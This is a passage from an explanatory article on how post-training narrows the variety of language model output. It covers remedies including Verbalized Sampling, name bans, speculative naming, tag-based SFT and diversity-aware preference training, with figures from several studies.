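Verbalized Sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of the ordinary prompt, but asking for a plain list produced 59 to 89 percent of that gain. The diversity score covers all 30 answers, so the stated probabilities weren't used to choose among them, and any effect they had came from asking for them. Human raters saw a clearer benefit for stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of stories scored 2.74 with the ordinary prompt, 2.76 with a plain list and 3.06 with Verbalized Sampling.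 For jokes, the plain list did nearly as well as Verbalized Sampling, scoring 2.93 compared with 3.01.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 at each stage of its post-training. With the ordinary prompt, diversity fell from 22.5 in the base model to 5.3 after DPO. Verbalized Sampling kept it at about 15, which the paper describes as recovering 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity. That percentage is the Verbalized Sampling score divided by the base model's score, but the prompt restored only about 56 percent of the diversity that post-training had removed. The two scores also measure different kinds of variety, because a model writing a list can avoid repeating its earlier answers, while the base model's samples are generated separately.

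### Whether the stated probabilities come from pretraining

Zhang and colleagues argue that the stated probabilities can approximate the distribution the model learned in pretraining. Their proof shows that a list could represent that distribution if it included every possible answer with its correct probability, but not that a model will write such a list.

In their one direct test, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet for every possible answer to "Name a US state", with a probability for each, and compared the results with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of web text. The KL divergence from those frequencies was 0.139 for GPT-4.1 and 0.150 for Claude, compared with 0.438 for a plain list from either model. But a plain list names every state once and so weights them equally, which means any probabilities that favoured California over Wyoming to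 a reasonable degree would fit better. A model could produce those from general knowledge of which states are large or famous. The researchers describe the test as a proof of concept on a toy task.

A second experiment with the same question suggests that the prompt changes the model's default from a single state to a list of states, without removing it. When asked 100 times to name a state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times. With Verbalized Sampling, the researchers collected 100 answers in five lists of 20. California appeared five times, and the lists covered only 20 states. If no list repeated a state, all five must have contained the same 20.

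Other evidence suggests that the probabilities are often unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with just asking for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, adding probabilities to the request raised coverage from 92.4 to 93.8 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but lowered it from 92.8 to 87.2 percent for GPT-4o. The probabilities do give users some control over variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash only for answers with probabilities below a threshold, lower thresholds produced more varied text, though an instruction to be unusual might have worked too. The results are good evidence that the models had kept many of the missing answers, but only weak evidence that they can report how common those answers were in pretraining.

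### Why temperature recovers less than a prompt

Raising the temperature usually isn't enough to bring out the missing answers, even if they are still in the model. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied why, using 14 language models. It mentions that GPT-5.5 repeatedly gave "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

Research has found two obstacles to restoring variety by changing how tokens are sampled. Models put most of the probability on a few acceptable tokens, and raising the temperature makes other acceptable tokens more likely, but also thousands of unsuitable ones. Acceptable and unsuitable tokens are also mixed together further down the ranking, so any cutoff that excludes the unsuitable ones discards some acceptable ones too. These losses multiply over a long answer. If the cutoff discards half of the acceptable continuations at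 each of ten steps, only about one in 1,000 acceptable sequences remains.

To test whether useful alternatives were present, the researchers had an AI judge label tokens by whether they led to an acceptable answer. They then restricted the first two steps of each answer to acceptable tokens and let the model continue normally. Diversity of meaning was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 with no cutoff. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to name a random US state, a program without the labels, given only the number of valid tokens at each step, could recover every state evenly and without errors. The model had therefore ranked all the valid tokens above the invalid ones but had not spread probability evenly among them.

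This helps explain an apparent conflict with Karouzos and colleagues, who conclude that changes at inference (when the model is in use) cannot repair the loss of variety on their own. The only such change they tested was having the Olmo 3 Think models answer without reasoning first. The researchers always drew separate answers to an ordinary prompt and never asked for several at once, so their evidence does not rule out that a different prompt could restore variety.

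Prompts have not closed the whole gap either. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 at sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Asking for several different stories in one conversation, or having the model brainstorm before writing, made the instruction-tuned models more varied, but they remained much less varied than the base models. Both base families became more varied with size, while their instruction-tuned versions generally became less so. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from their method as smaller ones. The two findings about size are compatible if larger models keep more answers but express fewer of them by default.

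### Banning names and tracking them

A user who is tired of Elara can tell a model not to use the name. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested this and seven other conditions in their study of 20 models and 44,782 stories. They measured repetition by the chance that two characters, drawn at random from one model's stories, have the same name:

SR = Σ c(c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here c is the number of characters with a given name, the sum runs over all names, and N is the total number of characters. If three of ten characters are called Elara and the other seven all have different names, the chance is 6/90, or 6.7 percent. Without any remedy, the models averaged 7.3 percent.

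A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help. Banning each model's 20 most common names nearly stopped it from repeating them, but other names began to recur. Gemma used Hemlock 44 times, and a version of Gemma that other researchers had trained to avoid overused phrases repeated Fitzwilliam. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters, named 78 of them Zorvath.

The researchers' own method, speculative naming, separates the choice of names from the writing:

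1. The model writes a story with placeholders for the characters' names.
2. It proposes five sets of names, each with a probability, as in Verbalized Sampling.
3. A program scores every name by how common it was in the model's ordinary stories or in the current run, whichever is higher.
4. The program chooses a set, fills in the names and updates its count.

In one version, the chance of choosing set i is proportional to pᵢ × exp(−λsᵢ). Here pᵢ is the set's stated probability, sᵢ is the total score of its names and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one set has a stated probability of 0.6 and a score of 0.2, while another has a probability of 0.2 and a score of zero. With λ at 10, the program picks the second set 71 percent of the time. In a stricter version, the program takes the most probable set in which every name scores below 2 percent.

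| Method | Chance of a shared name | English names found in US records |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 7.3% | 52% |
| Ban on 20 names | 1.6% | 20% |
| Five sets, no tracking (λ = 0) | 0.8% | 43% |
| Five sets, λ = 10 | 0.5% | 44% |
| Five sets, strict rule | 0.4% | 44% |

In the paper's figures, repetition of new names after the ban was 1.4 percent, about a fifth of the repetition of familiar names before it. This is a smaller effect than the paper describes when it says that the replacement names concentrate just as heavily. The more serious problem was that the ban pushed models toward invented names.

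Most of the improvement came from proposing several sets of names, which cut repetition by 89 percent before any tracking. Placeholders alone cannot explain the drop, since Elara was still the most common name in 8 of 19 models when they filled the placeholders without proposing alternatives. The study did not test five sets without probabilities, so it can't show whether the probabilities mattered.

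It provides evidence against reading the numbers as pretraining frequencies. Without tracking, Elara remained the most common name in one Qwen model's output throughout a run of 209 stories, at 9 to 12 percent of characters. Qwen's pretraining data are not public, but the name is very rare in novels and in Olmo's pretraining fiction. The names the model proposed probably came from its habits as an assistant.

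The 0.4 percent figure also counts Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names. When the researchers compared only first names, repetition under the strict rule was 1.0 percent, only slightly below the 1.1 percent achieved when a second AI reviewed each story and requested changes. Fresh names also did not make the plots more varied. When three readers, including the paper's first author, compared the stories blind, neither the ordinary stories nor those from the strict rule had a clear advantage.

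### Protecting the choice of subject during SFT

Developers can remove the cause of a single habit, as OpenAI did with the reward that favoured goblins, but fixing a general loss of variety takes a broader change. Springer and colleagues treat an answer as involving two choices, what to write about and how to write it. SFT should improve how the model writes, but it also teaches the model the narrow range of subjects in its examples.

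Their method has the model write out the first choice as tags. During pretraining, another model adds short tags, such as topic, setting and characters, before each passage, so the new model learns to predict tags as well as text. In SFT, each example has the prompt, then tags, then the answer, but the loss ignores the tags. The model therefore learns to write an answer that fits the tags without learning which tags are common in the SFT data. Given a prompt, the finished model writes its own tags and then an answer that fits them.

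The researchers trained models of three sizes and measured the entropy of story features such as location, genre and the main character's name. Higher entropy means more variety.

| Model | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Training with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same model without writing tags first | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

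The method closed about 85 percent of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model at the largest size, 56 percent at the middle size, and 73 percent at the smallest. Average scores on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within about 1.5 points of those for ordinary SFT.

The last row of the table helps identify the cause. With the same weights, the largest model's output was almost as varied as a base model's when it wrote tags first, and almost as narrow as an ordinary assistant's when it did not. The model could still produce varied output after SFT, but only by first writing tags, the step that SFT had left alone. Using tags only in SFT was not enough, because models without tagged pretraining stayed close to ordinary SFT models.

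To test the influence of the SFT data directly, researchers in a separate experiment trained 2.5-billion-parameter models on equally large sets of about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on more topics wrote stories about more topics. Training with tags made the output depend much less on the data. This is stronger evidence that narrow examples cause narrow output than a comparison of released models could provide, but the models were small and had no preference training.

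### Preferring rare answers that are good

Ordinary DPO often pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but chooses the pairs differently. It samples many answers to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and forms a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. The preferred answer is the rarest in the high-scoring group, and the rejected answer is the most common in the low-scoring group. If four high-scoring stories are set in a lighthouse and one in a harbour, the harbour story becomes the preferred answer even if a lighthouse story scored slightly higher.

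In one test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to generate a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation. Before the new training, it gave the name Astrid more than 10 percent of the time. Every answer in the correct format received the same reward, so the two answers in each of the main training pairs differed only in how common their details were. The method produced personal details that were 45.6 percent more diverse than those from ordinary DPO trained on newly sampled answers. In story tasks, diversity rose by 74.6 percent with similar win rates.

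DPO does not inevitably cause collapse, because the same loss can narrow or widen a model's output depending on the preference pairs. The experiment does not show that pair selection caused the original preference for Astrid, which the model had before this training. The method is also not designed to restore the base model's proportions. Unlike stance-distribution matching, it sets no target mix and favours whatever the model rarely writes.

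A successor, *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), uses reinforcement learning and lets the user decide when to ask for variety. During training, Qwen3-8B answers each prompt six times, under system prompts that call it role 1, role 2 and so on. An answer earns a diversity reward based on its distance in meaning from the most similar of the other five:

d = min (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The training reward measures distance between the embeddings of answers, so two identical answers both earn zero. An answer earns this reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt, so the model can't earn it with strange or irrelevant text. On requests held out from training, average diversity was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the strongest version of Lanchantin and colleagues' method. Part of that advantage may come from using several different system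 prompts, and the model was trained directly on embedding distance. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades.

### Costs, and questions with one right answer

Generating five answers takes longer than generating one, and speculative naming used 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary story. Zhang and colleagues also found that longer lists were more varied but lower in quality, and that less capable models sometimes wrote worse answers when asked for a list with probabilities. Asking the model to reason before writing the list reduced this problem, and larger models that reasoned first wrote better than they did with the ordinary prompt.

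Verbalized Sampling did not reduce factual accuracy in tests. Models using it answered 33 percent of 300 short factual questions correctly, compared with 31 percent with the ordinary prompt. However, this score used the answer with the highest stated probability, or the first in the list, not a random draw. If a model gives the correct date a probability of 70 percent, a random draw would be wrong 30 percent of the time. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell only slightly, from 98.2 to 97.5 percent.

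Variety can still help with questions that have one right answer. Reliability is often improved by voting, which means sampling several solutions and keeping the most frequent answer. This helps only if the samples don't all make the same mistake. Karouzos and colleagues compared two Olmo 3 models that each solved about 49 percent of a set of algebra problems on the first try. One was trained by reinforcement learning alone, and the other was a Think model answering without reasoning. The first model's correct solutions were twice as varied, and voting over 16 samples raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model do worse, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception being tested.

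Reinforcement learning depends on variety too, since a model cannot be rewarded for a solution it never tries. *PRISM* (2026, unrelated to the preference dataset of that name) trains models to produce varied samples on demand before reinforcement learning starts. It reports that this kept solutions to mathematics and coding problems varied during later training, while models that began with ordinary SFT lost that variety.

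The roles in *Forty Shades of Blue* offer a practical compromise for requests such as Einstein's date of birth. When the user leaves out the role, the model gives a single answer in its usual manner, and its average score on seven general tests was 10.3 points higher than before training. The user still has to know whether a question calls for one answer or a variety.
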